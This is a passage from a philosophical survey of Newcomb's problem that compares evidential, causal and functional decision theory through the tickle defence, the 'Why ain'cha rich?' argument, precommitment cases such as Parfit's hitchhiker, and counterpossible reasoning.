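Huttegger instead assumes that the gap keeps shrinking as long as the agent keeps thinking, because she is still learning about her own attitudes. In Skyrms's model, the gap depends on how sure she is of what she will do, so it stops shrinking when she gets stuck. Huttegger sees no reason for a rational agent to stop thinking just because two acts have the same V, when her choice is still correlated with the contents of the box.

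An agent in this model may also start by growing more confident that she will take one box. When the gap has shrunk to 0.1, the V of one-boxing is still $99,000 higher. But when the gap falls below 0.001, two-boxing has the higher V, and she then grows more confident that she will take both boxes, until she is certain of it. In one version of the model, she also becomes certain that the opaque box is empty whatever she does, so V is $0 for taking one box and $1,000 for taking both.

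If the gap reaches zero, V and U agree because her choice is no longer evidence about the box. Huttegger adds to Eells's and Jeffrey's accounts by explaining how she can get there without becoming stuck. Whether the gap does reach zero depends on what she can learn by thinking.

### A predictor who knows more than the agent

Huttegger does not think deliberation always removes the correlation. Deliberation may repeat itself without producing new information, or there may be evidence that the agent cannot reach by introspection. In particular, she may believe the predictor knows more about how she makes decisions than she does. Her choice can then be evidence about the contents of the box even after she has learned everything she can about her own beliefs and desires.

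One of AlexMennen's readers thought that an agent could work out by introspection whether she was a one-boxer or a two-boxer, and infer what was in the box. She would then be in the position of someone who could see the contents, and V would favour taking both. AlexMennen replied that the predictor responds to her final decision, so noticing an inclination doesn't completely screen off that decision from the prediction. The reader is right, and the tickle defence succeeds, if the predictor only detects an inclination that she can also detect. But if he can foresee when people will go against their inclinations, her choice is still evidence about what is in the box.

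The tickle defence fails in Newcomb's problem if the predictor has a little knowledge that the agent lacks. In the smoking case, V agrees with U as long as the remaining gap is below 0.1, but in Newcomb's problem the gap has to be below 0.001. Suppose the agent has learned all she can about herself, and the predictor's accuracy given what she knows is r for either choice. V then favours one-boxing if r is above the usual threshold of 0.5005, so an r of 0.51 is enough. The defence can therefore make V agree with U in many medical cases without solving Newcomb's problem.

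Huttegger says that someone acts with *integrity* if her choice depends only on her credences, her utilities and a decision rule that she regards as correct. If her choice is still correlated with the contents of the box after she knows all her attitudes, she must believe that something else is influencing it, which Huttegger thinks is a problem for her. On his account, causal and evidential decision theory recommend different acts only for agents who do not expect to be fully effective. He adds that a causal decision theorist may be influenced by hidden factors in the same way. She takes both boxes, but she can't believe that her reasons alone determined her choice.

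This narrows the disagreement, but the disagreement still covers the standard story. The story doesn't guarantee that the agent understands herself as well as the predictor does, and Huttegger accepts that she need not be irrational to think the predictor understands her better.

Price (2011), in *Causation, Chance and the Rational Significance of Supernatural Evidence*, accepts a similar division. He agrees with causal decision theorists about realistic cases such as the medical ones, and with evidentialists about the most "supernatural" versions of Newcomb's problem. He supports this with an example in which you can bet on a fair coin. A winning bet on heads pays $100, a winning bet on tails pays $50, and a losing bet costs you nothing. Satan, whom you have reason to trust, tells you that when you bet, the coin lands tails about 99 per cent of the time. If you go by the coin's chances,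 a bet on heads is worth $50 and a bet on tails $25, but if you go by what Satan has told you, they are worth $1 and $49.50.

Price thinks you should bet on tails and argues that Lewis cannot comfortably agree. Lewis held that reliable foreknowledge overrides chances, but his decision theory uses unconditional credences, and Satan has told you only what happens if you bet. If you may also decline to bet, Price thinks Lewis's theory must use a credence of one half in tails and recommend heads.

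That doesn't seem to follow if you expect to accept a bet that costs nothing. If you are 95 per cent sure that you will bet, your unconditional credence in tails is 0.95 × 0.99 + 0.05 × 0.5, or about 0.97, so U is also higher for betting on tails. This is because tails is equally likely whichever side you bet on. In Newcomb's problem the million is much more likely to be there if you take one box, so a causal decision theorist can follow Satan's tip and still take both boxes.

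## The argument for taking one box

One-boxers usually begin by pointing out that people who take one box nearly always leave with $1,000,000, while people who take both nearly always leave with $1,000. This fact can support one-boxing in three ways. First, it can show that one-boxing has the higher V, though this will persuade only someone who already thinks an agent should maximise V. Second, one-boxers can use it to test decision theories, arguing that good advice should not leave the people who follow it foreseeably poor. Third, if the predictor is never wrong, it can suggest that the agent is choosing between $1,000,000 and $1,000, because no other outcome will occur.

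### The argument from riches

Philosophers call the test of decision theories the "Why ain'cha rich?" argument, after a taunt that one-boxers aim at two-boxers. It has four premises:

1. On average, one-boxers leave Newcomb's problem richer than two-boxers.
2. Everyone can foresee this before choosing.
3. One-boxers and two-boxers face the same choice, and all of them want money.
4. If people who face the same choice foreseeably get more of what they want by choosing one way, that is the rational way to choose.

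It follows that taking one box is rational and taking both is not.

Wells points out in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem* (2019) that anyone who accepts the description of the predictor also has to accept the claim about averages, so nobody needs to run an experiment to check it.

The claim about foresight matters because wealth alone doesn't show that a choice was wise. A lottery winner may be richer than his neighbour and still have been foolish to buy the ticket. One-boxers think their own wealth is different because they could foresee it. *Newcomb University*, a philosophical dialogue, quotes a 2018 remark in which Ahmed likens the certainty that one-boxing will enrich us to the certainty that fire will burn.

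Two-boxers occasionally leave with $1,001,000. In Gallow's dialogue *Riches and Rationality* (2021), a one-boxer explains why this is no comfort. The more often someone plays, the closer her average winnings are likely to come to the expected return on her choice. If the predictor is right nine times in ten, that return is $900,000 for taking one box and $101,000 for taking both, so it is predictable that two-boxers will tend to win less.

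But this explanation may make the argument the same as the one about V, since "expected return" is just another name for V. Wells objects that an argument with the premise that we should maximise expected return assumes what the causal decision theorist denies. He thinks the argument is stronger as an inference to the best explanation. Evidentialists get richer than causalists in Newcomb's problem, and the best explanation is supposed to be that evidential decision theory gives rational advice. We can assess that claim without first taking a view about V, but we can also look for a better explanation.

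### Who had a chance at the million

Gibbard and Harper replied that if someone is very good at predicting behaviour and richly rewards the irrationality he predicts, then "irrationality will be richly rewarded". Lewis agreed in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981), though he preferred to speak of "pre-rewarding" irrationality, since one-boxing doesn't cause the reward. He said two-boxers never had any choice about whether to have a million, because their opaque boxes were already empty when they chose.

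Gibbard and Harper's reply assumes that one-boxing is irrational. The conditional alone does not establish this, so they need the argument from dominance, which the one-boxer rejects. Their reply explains how a two-boxer can be both right and poor, but it gives the one-boxer no new reason to think she is wrong.

The point about opportunity does not depend on calling anybody irrational. Wells makes it with a game called Bluecomb. The boxes are the same as in Newcomb's Problem, but yesterday a reliable observer looked at the player and put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if he judged that the player had blue eyes. Blue, who has blue eyes, takes only the opaque box every month and nearly always gets $1,000,000. Green, who has green eyes, takes both boxes and nearly always gets $1,000. Blue ends up much richer, despite giving up $1,000 a month by leaving the other box.

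Now suppose Newcomb's predictor scans people's brains and fills the box for anyone with a certain neural property, which one-boxers tend to have and two-boxers tend to lack. Wells thinks one-boxers do better for the same reason, which is that they keep getting the opportunity to win a million and two-boxers do not.

An evidentialist agrees that Blue is a fool. Blue knows the colour of his eyes, so his choice gives him no further evidence about the box, and V favours taking both. The Newcomb player doesn't know what the scan showed, so one-boxing could still be rational for her. But Bluecomb shows that being rich doesn't imply having chosen well, which is enough for the two-boxer to answer the taunt.

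*Frankfurt cases and the Newcomb Problem* challenges the reply that two-boxers had no opportunity to win more. In a Frankfurt case, someone stands ready to intervene if a person is about to choose differently, but never has to. Many philosophers say that the person therefore had no opportunity to do otherwise. The paper argues that anyone who accepts this view of Frankfurt cases cannot also excuse two-boxers for lack of opportunity. A two-boxer who finds this convincing can reject that view and keep the excuse.

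Even evidentialists need to limit the argument from riches. Gallow credits Gibbard and Harper with a version of the game in which both boxes are transparent. One player, Fred, sees a million dollars in one box and $1,000 in the other, and takes only the million. Someone who takes one box in the standard game would, if she saw that the million was missing, take the $1,000 and think Fred silly for leaving his. Yet Fred is richer. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz notes that evidential and causal decision theorists alike take both boxes in this game and generally find no million, while people who would leave the $1,000 generally find one.

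The one-boxer in Gallow's dialogue answers, following Ahmed, that she and Fred were not making the same choice. Two people make the same choice only if they have the same options, evidence, probabilities and desires, and Fred could see a million. By that standard, one-boxers and two-boxers in the original problem do face the same choice, because neither can see into the opaque box. The two-boxer's stricter standard also requires the box to have the same contents. They disagree about whether such hidden facts count in deciding if two choices are the same, and comparing their winnings is fair only if those facts don't count.

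### Lewis's standoff

Lewis had hoped both sides could accept that, whatever rationality turns out to be, a good enough predictor could arrange for rational people to end up poor. He concluded, with regret, that one-boxers can consistently deny this.

To see why, suppose the predictor announces that he will now leave a million only if he predicts that the agent will make the choice with the lower V. If the two choices have equal V, he will leave nothing. The agent is nearly certain that the prediction is correct.

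- Suppose one-boxing has the lower V. Then the million is almost certainly there if she takes one box and almost certainly absent if she takes both. But that makes V about $1,000,000 for one box and $1,000 for both, so one-boxing has the higher V after all.
- Suppose two-boxing has the lower V. Then the million almost certainly accompanies taking both, which makes V about $1,001,000 for both boxes and about $0 for one.
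- Suppose the two are equal. Then he leaves no million, and V is $1,000 for both boxes and $0 for one, so they are not equal.

Each supposition contradicts itself, so no predictor could carry out the plan. An agent who expects a fortune to accompany an act has evidence that gives the act a high V. A predictor can still reward evidentialists for what they consider irrational, but only by surprising them. Two-boxers in Newcomb's problem cannot claim they were surprised, because they knew the predictor's policy.

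As a way out, people who discussed the paper with Lewis suggested that the agent might be sure she will do whatever has the higher V, infer that there is no million for her, and take both boxes to get the thousand. Lewis replied that someone who is sure what she will do is no longer deliberating. She gives taking one box a probability of zero, so the probability of the million given that act is undefined, and so is the act's V.

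He called the result a standoff, since two-boxers may go on thinking that the one-boxers' millions prove nothing and one-boxers may go on disagreeing. Bales, in *Richness and rationality* (2018), also holds that the argument from riches ends in deadlock. He counts Horgan among those who think it settles nothing, even though Horgan takes one box.

The evidentialist's side of the standoff is a little hollow. Her theory never tells her to choose an act that she expects to leave her poorer than the alternative, but that is just what maximising V means, so the point will mainly impress people who already wanted a theory with that feature.

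### Betting on the Red Sox

A causal decision theorist could do better than a standoff by finding a case in which evidentialists foreseeably end up poorer. Arntzenius (2007) thought he had found one in *No Regrets*. He held that rational people never make choices they can already tell they will regret, and argued that evidential decision theory violates this maxim while causal decision theory does not.

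In his example, the Yankees win 90 per cent of their games against the Red Sox. Before each game you must bet on one of the teams. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, while a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before you bet, a perfect predictor tells you whether you will win.

If he says that you will win, betting on the Yankees will bring you $1 and betting on the Red Sox $2. If he says that you will lose, the Yankees will cost you $2 and the Red Sox $1. Either way V favours the Red Sox, who lose nine games in ten. The causal decision theorist, according to Arntzenius, reasons that her bet has no effect on the game and goes on betting on the Yankees. These are the results over 100 typical games:

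| | Hears that she will win | Hears that she will lose | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always bets on the Yankees | 90 games, +$1 each | 10 games, −$2 each | +$70 |
| Always bets on the Red Sox | 10 games, +$2 each | 90 games, −$1 each | −$70 |

Ahmed and Price (2011) reply in *Arntzenius on “Why ain’cha rich?”* that the example is subtly incoherent. Wells agrees that it fails and explains why in terms of what the bettor knows. Before she hears from the predictor, she expects bets on the Yankees to do better, and betting on the Yankees also maximizes V. After she hears from him, betting on the Red Sox maximizes V, but she now expects that bet to do better too, since among people with the same message, those who bet on the Red Sox always come out a dollar ahead. Evidential decision theory therefore never recommends a bet that she expects at the time to leave her poorer.

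A causal decision theorist will still point to the totals in the table. The evidentialist has to reply that comparing totals is unfair because the bettors kept getting different messages. That sounds much like the two-boxer's complaint that the players kept getting different boxes. The evidentialist can distinguish the two cases, because a bettor has heard her message and a player can't see into her box, but she can't dismiss the two-boxer's complaint as mere resentment at winning less.

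Arntzenius's example has a further flaw. The causal decision theorist sticks to the Yankees only if she has no idea which way she will bet. Suppose she hears that she will lose. The Yankees will then win if and only if she bets on the Red Sox, and betting on the Yankees has the higher U only if she thinks they have more than a two-thirds chance of winning. So she must be more than two-thirds confident that she will bet on the Red Sox, but she can't be if she expects to follow her theory and bet on the Yankees. Wells adds that she would pay a small fee to silence the predictor, just as an evidentialist would.

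### A case with equal opportunities

Wells then built a case in which all players have equal opportunities. A box contains either a cheque for $6,000 or a bill for $4,000, depending on the toss of a fair coin. The player can take the box for free or pay $3,000 for it. So far, there is obviously no reason to pay.

A predictor has forecast whether the player will pay for the box. He turned a light on if the box holds the cheque and he forecast that she would take it free, and off if the box holds the bill and he forecast that she would pay. In the other two cases, he set the light by tossing a coin. The player may look at the light before she chooses, or spend $2,000 to choose without looking.

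Suppose, as Wells does to keep things simple, that she believes the predictor is perfect. If she sees the light on and pays for the box, he forecast that, and the light could then be on only if the cheque is inside. She gains $6,000 − $3,000 = $3,000. If she sees the light on and takes the box free, the cheque has a probability of two thirds, since the light was sure to be on with the cheque inside and had an even chance with the bill. V is then 2/3 × $6,000 − 1/3 × $4,000, or about $2,667. The other figures follow in the same way:

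| What she knows | V of paying $3,000 | V of taking it free |
|---|---|---|
| The light is on | $3,000 | $2,667 |
| The light is off | −$3,667 | −$4,000 |
| She has not looked | −$2,000 | $1,000 |

An evidentialist who looks at the light will therefore pay for the box whatever she sees, although before looking she hopes not to pay. If she can foresee this, she spends the $2,000 to avoid seeing the light, takes the box free, and loses $1,000 a game on average. A causal decision theorist has no reason to spend the $2,000. She takes the box free whatever the light shows, because its contents are settled and not paying leaves her $3,000 better off. She gains $1,000 a game on average. The conclusion still holds if the predictor is only 99 per cent reliable.

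The causal decision theorist can now ask the evidentialist why she isn't rich. Both find the cheque half the time, so the evidentialist can't explain the difference in wealth by the contents of her boxes. Wells first considered a simpler case in which an evidentialist pays not to see into Newcomb's opaque box. That case doesn't support a riches argument against her, because evidentialists end up richer than causal decision theorists there even after paying.

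One defence is that the evidentialist only needs a way to bind herself. If she could hand a card to a proxy with the instruction "look, then take it free", she would do as well as anyone. Perhaps we shouldn't fault a theory for losses that arise only when people lack this ability. Wells replies that the causal decision theorist can't bind herself either and still makes money, so this inability can't explain why the evidentialist does worse.

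The evidentialist might also say that the two players face different choices from the start, and that each makes the best of her own situation. Looking is worth −$2,000 to the evidentialist player, because she will go on to pay for the box if she looks, while it is worth $1,000 to her rival. That is true, but the situations differ only because of the theory each player is about to follow, and it seems fair to hold that against the theory. Wells rejected evidential decision theory because of this case. It is at least as good an argument against the theory as the argument from riches is against causal decision theory, since both of Wells's players had the same amount of money in front of them.

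Lewis's proof still stands, because Wells's case is not the kind that Lewis showed was impossible. Nobody in Wells's case gets a large reward for making one particular choice.

### Money found and money earned

Gallow's dialogue is an attempt to say what connection between rationality and wealth a two-boxer should accept, if she doesn't want to deny that there is any. Her first idea is to equalise the opportunities by supposing that both players meet the same run of boxes. With a predictor who is right nine times in ten, the average winnings are:

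| | The run a one-boxer expects (full 90% of the time) | The run a two-boxer expects (full 10% of the time) |
|---|---|---|
| Takes one box | $900,000 | $100,000 |
| Takes both | $901,000 | $101,000 |

One-boxers compare the average winnings from taking one box, $900,000, with the average from taking both, $101,000. Two-boxers compare the payoffs with the contents of the opaque box held fixed, in which case taking both always yields $1,000 more.

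One-boxers have a good objection to this, which Gallow raises about a different game. If someone takes both boxes and averages $901,000, the predictor gets that person wrong nine times in ten. The comparison is hardly fair either, because it sets a predictable player against an unpredictable one.

So Gallow's two-boxer looks at each player's own run and measures how much her choices *earned* compared with what the other choice would have brought from the same boxes. By that measure, two-boxing earns $1,000 a round and one-boxing loses $1,000. The million is more like an inheritance, and we judge an heir's skill as an investor by what he did with the fortune, not by how rich he is.

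The one-boxer objects that her fortune rose by a million when she opened the box. But suppose the predictor had paid the million into her bank account the day before, without letting her check the balance, and had then offered her the thousand. She would still turn it down for the same reason, and nobody could say that doing so had raised her fortune. Whether the million is in a bank or a box shouldn't affect what her choice earned her.

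This standard has an awkward consequence when people must choose between two envelopes. One holds $20. The other holds $100 if a predictor, who is right nine times in ten, forecast that you would take the $20, and is otherwise empty. People who take the $20 get $20, and people who take the other envelope average $10. But the first group passes up an envelope worth $90 on average, a loss of $70, while the second group loses only $10 by passing up the $20. Gallow's two-boxer must therefore recommend the envelope that leaves people with $10 on average. The one-boxer calls this silly, and it is hard not to have some sympathy. If money earned is the right measure in Newcomb's problem, the two-boxer has to accept it here too.

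The dialogue ends without agreement. The one-boxer admits that leaving the thousand didn't cause the million to be there, but she thinks she can take credit for the million because her choice was evidence that it was there.

### What is a two-boxer trying to do?

Harold Noonan makes a related objection in *Two-boxing is irrational*, without relying on averages. Someone who has decided to take both boxes but hasn't yet done so can't be aiming at a million dollars, because he expects an empty box. He can't be aiming just to get some money either, since he has to admit that he will get more than nothing if he takes one box. He can only say that he wants more than he *would* get if he took one box.

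Noonan allows that people sometimes have aims of this kind. He imagines a businessman obsessed with doing better than his rival would in his place. The businessman can make $900,000 easily, $2 million honestly but with effort, or $3 million dishonestly, and he thinks the rival would have made $1 million. Given that belief, his obsession gives him the plain aim of making more than $1 million, which rules out the easy deal. Noonan holds that an aim that can only be stated with a "would" can justify an act only if, together with the agent's beliefs, it generates an aim that can be stated without one and that the act achieves.

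Noonan argues that the two-boxer fails this test. The two-boxer believes that the opaque box is empty and that he would get $0 by taking it alone, so his plain aim becomes getting more than $0. But he already believed that people who take one box get a million dollars, and deciding to take both has given him no reason to stop believing it. So the aim of getting more than $0 gives him no reason to prefer two boxes. The one-boxer's plain aim is to get a million dollars, and she doesn't expect to achieve it by taking both.

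A causal decision theorist has a decent reason to reject the principle, and Noonan says that she must. Noonan's example of a plain aim is flossing to keep one's gums healthy. Suppose a dentist assures you that your gums will stay healthy whether or not you floss. You still want healthy gums, and you will have them if you floss, but you no longer have that reason to floss. The aim was a reason for flossing only because your gums *would* have been worse without it. If even ordinary reasons depend on what would happen otherwise, it is odd to exclude that consideration from Newcomb's problem.

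The two-boxer might also say that she aims to have the $1,000 from the transparent box on top of whatever is in the other. Two-boxing achieves that and one-boxing doesn't. Noonan can object that someone who cares only about money should care about the total, not its source. The two-boxer agrees, but she thinks she controls only part of the total, so she attends to that part. Insisting that she compare the totals she expects given each act amounts to insisting that she maximize V.

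### When the predictor is never wrong

Many people think the question is settled if the predictor is perfect. The two outcomes in which the predictor is wrong are then ruled out, so the agent gets $1,000,000 by taking one box and $1,000 by taking both.

Gibbard and Harper did not accept this. They held that their analysis still applies to an "infallible" predictor, meaning one who in fact always predicts correctly. If a person who took both boxes had taken only the opaque box, he would have found it empty. The predictor would then have been wrong, but this is consistent with the predictor always being right in fact, because the person actually took both. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sobel also held that certainty doesn't change the character of the problem.

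Continuity supports Sobel's position. With an accuracy of 0.999999, all four results are possible and two-boxing dominates, and it would be strange if removing the remaining one-in-a-million chance of error reversed the advice. But someone who finds it obvious that she should take one box when the predictor is certain to be right can use the same reasoning to ask why one error in a million rounds should make her take both.

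"Infallible" can mean that the predictor never makes a mistake or that he cannot make one. If he merely never makes one, he might still have been wrong had somebody chosen differently. In that case we can't learn what *would* occur by crossing out the results that *will* not, and Gibbard and Harper's answer is a good one. But if it is impossible, in the strongest sense, for him to be wrong, then there is no possible world in which the box is empty and she takes it alone. The two-boxer's argument needs both acts to be possible with the contents as they are. Since one of them is not, she can no longer say that the contents would have been the same whatever she did.

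The agent may also start to wonder how the predictor gets it right. According to Neal, the philosopher McKay suggested in 2004 that someone facing a perfectly accurate predictor might decide that her action can influence his apparently earlier action, though McKay thought backward causation brings many new problems. An agent who concluded this would no longer believe the story as Nozick told it.

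On Neal's account of near-perfect prediction, she might instead suspect that she is the predictor's simulation. This assumes a functionalist view of the mind, on which being conscious is a matter of how a system works and not of what it consists of. Suppose her credence that she is the simulation is s, and that in either case she wants the real person to get as much money as possible. If she is the simulation, choosing one box puts the million there. If she is the real person, it costs $1,000. So

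U(one box) − U(both boxes) = s × $1,000,000 − (1 − s) × $1,000,

which is positive whenever s is above about 0.001. A suspicion of one in a thousand is enough for causal decision theory to recommend one box. Neal adds a complication for simulations that are less than perfect. If the predictor runs several of them to improve his forecast, she may do best to choose at random.

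## Rational acts, dispositions and policies

A causal decision theorist who finds the boxes already filled should take both. If she hears about the predictor early enough to influence its prediction, the same theory recommends making sure she will take only one.

Suppose she learns on Monday that a predictor will examine her on Tuesday, fill the boxes that night and let her choose on Wednesday. His accuracy is 0.99. On Monday she can sign a contract that forces her to take one box. Signing would change what he finds on Tuesday, so the probability that the million would be there now depends on what she does:

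U(sign) = 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000

U(do not sign) = 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000.

The second line assumes that without a contract she will take both boxes. On Monday she should pay up to $979,000 for the contract. On Wednesday, if a stranger unexpectedly offered to tear it up, she should pay him up to $1,000. Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers*, an online tutorial, gives a blunter version. The agent pays an assistant to threaten to shoot her if she takes the transparent box, and later pays again to make him go away.

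The smoker has no reason to bind herself in this way. A contract not to smoke would deprive her of a pleasure without changing her genes. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, infer from this contrast that the two problems must differ in a way that matters to the choice, although a causal decision theorist treats them alike when the time comes to choose.

### Rational irrationality

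Many causal decision theorists see no conflict between Monday's advice and Wednesday's. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they may hold that cultivating a disposition to take one box is rational even though taking one box is not. Someone who failed to prepare may have made a mistake, but taking both boxes is still rational in her current situation.

The philosopher James Joyce illustrates the position with two characters, in a passage that Arbital quotes at length. Irene refused the thousand and is rich, while Rachel took it and is not. Asked by Irene if she wishes she were more like her, Rachel can say yes, because she would have been better off as the type of person who refuses the money. But Joyce says that Rachel is "wishing for Irene's options, not sanctioning her choice".

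Derek Parfit defended the idea that it can be rational to make oneself act irrationally in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). In his example, a robber threatens to kill a man's children unless he opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily irrational. Threats no longer work on him, so the robber has nothing to gain by carrying them out. Taking the drug was rational, even though the man's behavior under its influence is irrational. On this view, a woman who makes herself a one-boxer on Monday acts rationally that day, even though she will act irrationally when she takes one box on Wednesday.

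David Gauthier rejected the division in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). He compared a *straightforward maximiser*, who always does what will benefit her most from then on, with a *constrained maximiser*, who keeps her agreements with people likely to keep theirs, even when she could gain by cheating. If people can tell the two types apart well enough, constrained maximisers get offers of cooperation that straightforward maximisers do not. Gauthier concluded that constrained maximisation is the rational disposition, and that acts expressing it are rational too.

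A case that philosophers call Parfit's hitchhiker shows what is at stake. A woman is dying in the desert, and a driver offers to take her to the city if she will pay him $1,000 when they arrive. He can't enforce the promise, but he is very good at detecting lies. Yudkowsky and Soares put his accuracy at 99 per cent and the cost of being left behind at the equivalent of $1,000,000. If he is equally good at recognising people who will pay and people who won't, their prospects are

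- someone who will pay: 0.99 × (−$1,000) + 0.01 × (−$1,000,000) = −$10,990
- someone who will not: 0.01 × $0 + 0.99 × (−$1,000,000) = −$990,000.

Once she is in the city, paying brings her nothing. Not paying has the higher V as well as the higher U, because she already knows that she is safe and paying is no further evidence of it. A selfish woman who foresees this can't honestly promise to pay, so the driver will probably leave her in the desert.

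Gauthier would say that she should pay. Someone who sides with Parfit would say that she should become a person who pays, if she can, but that paying is still irrational. The common feeling that she should pay is weak evidence for Gauthier's principle, since people may simply think it wrong to cheat a man who saved her life. If she also thinks it wrong, she has an ordinary reason to pay.

The principle also has bad implications for threats. Suppose a shopkeeper has become the sort of man who would burn down his own shop rather than pay a gang for protection. This disposition is useful because gangs that know about it leave him alone. But if one gang demands money anyway, Gauthier's principle implies that he should start the fire. Gauthier later narrowed the principle in *Assure and Threaten* (1994), requiring that, when the time comes to act, the agent can still expect to do better by carrying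 out her plan than if she had never adopted it. The hitchhiker meets this requirement, since she would be dead without her plan to pay, but the shopkeeper doesn't, because he would have been better off without his plan.

That repair is sensible, but it still counts a benefit that the hitchhiker can no longer lose. A causal decision theorist will ask why a rescue that has already happened is a reason to pay now. Gauthier can reply only that the plan would not have worked if the hitchhiker had intended to ask that question on arrival. This is true, but Parfit could accept it.

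Yudkowsky and Soares raise a different objection, that a correct theory of rational choice should endorse its own use. An agent who follows causal decision theory and expects to meet predictors would rather stop following it. They report that some causal decision theorists, including Joyce, accept this. It is less damaging than it sounds, because the agent's preferences change between Monday and Wednesday only as a result of a change in what she can influence, and the case of the robber's victim shows that a person can have good reason to give up even the best way of thinking temporarily.

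### How far a commitment reaches

A commitment helps an agent only with predictions based on what she is like after making it. Arbital describes an agent who, at 7 a.m., gains the power to rewrite her own decision procedure. At 9 a.m., a predictor will forecast her choice from a scan of her brain.

If the predictor makes his scan at 8 a.m., an agent who rewrites herself at 7 a.m. can affect what he sees, so by causal decision theory she should become a one-boxer. If he made the scan at 6 a.m., becoming a one-boxer would cost her $1,000 and gain her nothing, because the scan is already over. She should therefore become an agent who takes one box when the predictor relies on a scan made after the rewrite, and both boxes when he relies on one made before it.

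The predictor may be equally accurate in both cases, because a good enough scan at six would show him how she was going to rewrite herself at seven. She will still usually leave with $1,000 if the scan is early and about a million if it is late. The standard story is like the case with the early scan. If the agent first hears about the boxes after the predictor has examined her, a contract to take one box cannot affect the prediction and only makes her give up the $1,000.

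One way to avoid this dependence on dates is to ask what the agent would have bound herself to do before she had any evidence. In 2010 Christopher Meacham proposed a rule along these lines, cohesive decision theory, which recommends taking one box even when the agent had no opportunity to commit herself. But she then needs a reason to act as though she had made the commitment, and the fact that making it would have been useful doesn't obviously give her one.

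### Spohn's causal argument for one box

In *Reversing 30 Years of Discussion* (2011), Wolfgang Spohn argued that causal decision theorists should take one box even without an earlier contract. Ordinary decision models include the agent's acts and what those acts may affect, but leave out what causes the acts. Spohn's "reflexive" models add the agent's decision situation, meaning the beliefs, desires and intentions from which she acts. This situation causes her choice and, if the predictor also responds to it, helps cause the prediction. An agent who evaluates her decision situation by all of its effects can then count the million as an effect of the state of mind that leads to taking one box.

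Spohn also applied this idea to Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle. A billionaire will pay you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you ill for a day, but you don't have to drink it to be paid. You know you will have no reason to drink it after midnight, so it is hard to form the intention. Spohn argued that drinking the toxin, like taking one box, can be rational on causal grounds.

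We have seen Neal's objection that people change their minds after the prediction. But suppose Spohn is right that the relevant state of mind exists before the boxes are filled. A two-boxer can agree that it would be good to be in the state that leads to one-boxing, which is why she would have signed the contract on Monday. But she will say that by Wednesday she can only find out which state she was in. To reply, Spohn's defender has to hold that the agent, by making up her mind, also settles what the predictor was responding to. Functional decision theory makes a similar claim without requiring the decision to come before the prediction.

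### Functional decision theory

Yudkowsky and Soares developed the theory at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Soares and the philosopher Benjamin Levinstein later defended it in a philosophy journal. In *Cheating Death in Damascus* (2020), they say that an agent should consider which output of her decision function would lead to the best outcome, rather than which physical act would.

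A *decision function* takes an agent's beliefs, goals and observations as input and returns an act. When two physical systems compute the same function, Yudkowsky and Soares say that both *subjunctively depend* on it. If calculators in Paris and Tokyo are given the same sum, supposing that the sum had a different answer means supposing that both would display that answer. A mere correlation does not create this dependence. If both calculators happen to be pink, supposing that the Paris one were green gives us no reason to suppose that the Tokyo one would be too.

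In Newcomb's problem, the predictor has a model of the agent's reasoning, which might be a simulation or notes on paper. The theory treats the predictor's forecast as depending on the same function as the agent's choice. The two theories can then be written with the same formula. Let do(X = a) mean intervening to set a variable X to a, as in Sjölander's causal models, let F be the output of the agent's decision function, and let E[D] be the expected desirability of the result.

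Causal decision theory: choose a to maximise E[D | do(act = a)].

Functional decision theory: choose a to maximise E[D | do(F = a)].

Setting the act to "one box" does not change the contents of the opaque box, but setting F to "one box" changes both the act and whatever else depends on F, including the prediction. If the prediction is accurate with probability 0.99, the opaque box contains the million with probability 0.99 when F is set to "one box" and 0.01 when F is set to "both boxes". The expected payoffs are $990,000 for one box and $11,000 for both, so she should take one box.

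These figures are the same as those given by V, but the theory differs from evidential decision theory when the correlation does not come from the agent's decision function. The smoker's gene does not depend on her decision function, so setting F to "smoke" does not change the probability that she has the gene, and she should smoke. In *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, Isaacs and Levinstein (2024) accept Lewis's complaint that evidentialists manage the news, but deny that Newcomb's problem demonstrates it, because functional and cohesive decision theory also recommend taking one box in that problem.

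A better test is the termite letter described on Arbital. An honest and very reliable predictor writes to the owner of an apartment building and asks for $1,000. He assures her that either her building has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000, or he predicted that she would pay, but not both. An evidentialist pays, because paying is excellent evidence that she has no termites. Causal and functional decision theorists both refuse, because whether the building has termites does not depend on how she reasons about letters. Being disposed to pay only makes her lose $1,000 whenever the building has no termites and the predictor writes to her.

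Functional decision theory also recommends paying the driver, and taking one box when both boxes are transparent and the million is visible. In this version the predictor fills the larger box only if he forecasts that the agent will leave the thousand on seeing both boxes full. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that this problem resembles the hitchhiker's, because in both someone confers a benefit worth a million if he expects the agent to give up $1,000 after receiving it. They add that an agent who follows the theory never needs to pay for a blindfold or a contract, because she already acts as she would have bound herself to act.

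### Supposing that a function has a different output

The theory requires an agent to suppose something impossible. If her decision function returns "both boxes" for a certain input, that is a mathematical fact, just as 6,288 + 1,048 is 7,336. A conditional that begins "if the function returned 'one box' for that input" is therefore a *counterpossible*, a counterfactual whose if-clause could not be true. Yudkowsky and Soares say the main drawback of their theory compared with causal decision theory is that there is no satisfactory account of counterpossibles.

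Schwarz's *On Functional Decision Theory* explains why it is hard to reason about what would have happened if an agent's decision function had returned a different output. Mathematicians often suppose a falsehood, such as that there is a largest prime, to derive a contradiction. But everything follows from a contradiction, so an agent who reasons this way can conclude both that the opaque box would have been empty if her function had returned "both boxes" and that it would have held a million dollars. It is also unclear what else to hold fixed. If supposing a different output for one problem changes the outputs for others, the theory may recommend an act in the first problem because a different act is advantageous in another.

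Yudkowsky and Soares answer that people reason well enough in practice from assumptions that may be logically impossible. For example, mathematicians think about what would follow if there were only finitely many pairs of primes that differ by two, although either this claim or its negation is presumably contradictory. The comparison is more helpful for an agent who is still deliberating and doesn't yet know what her decision function returns than for one who has already worked it out.

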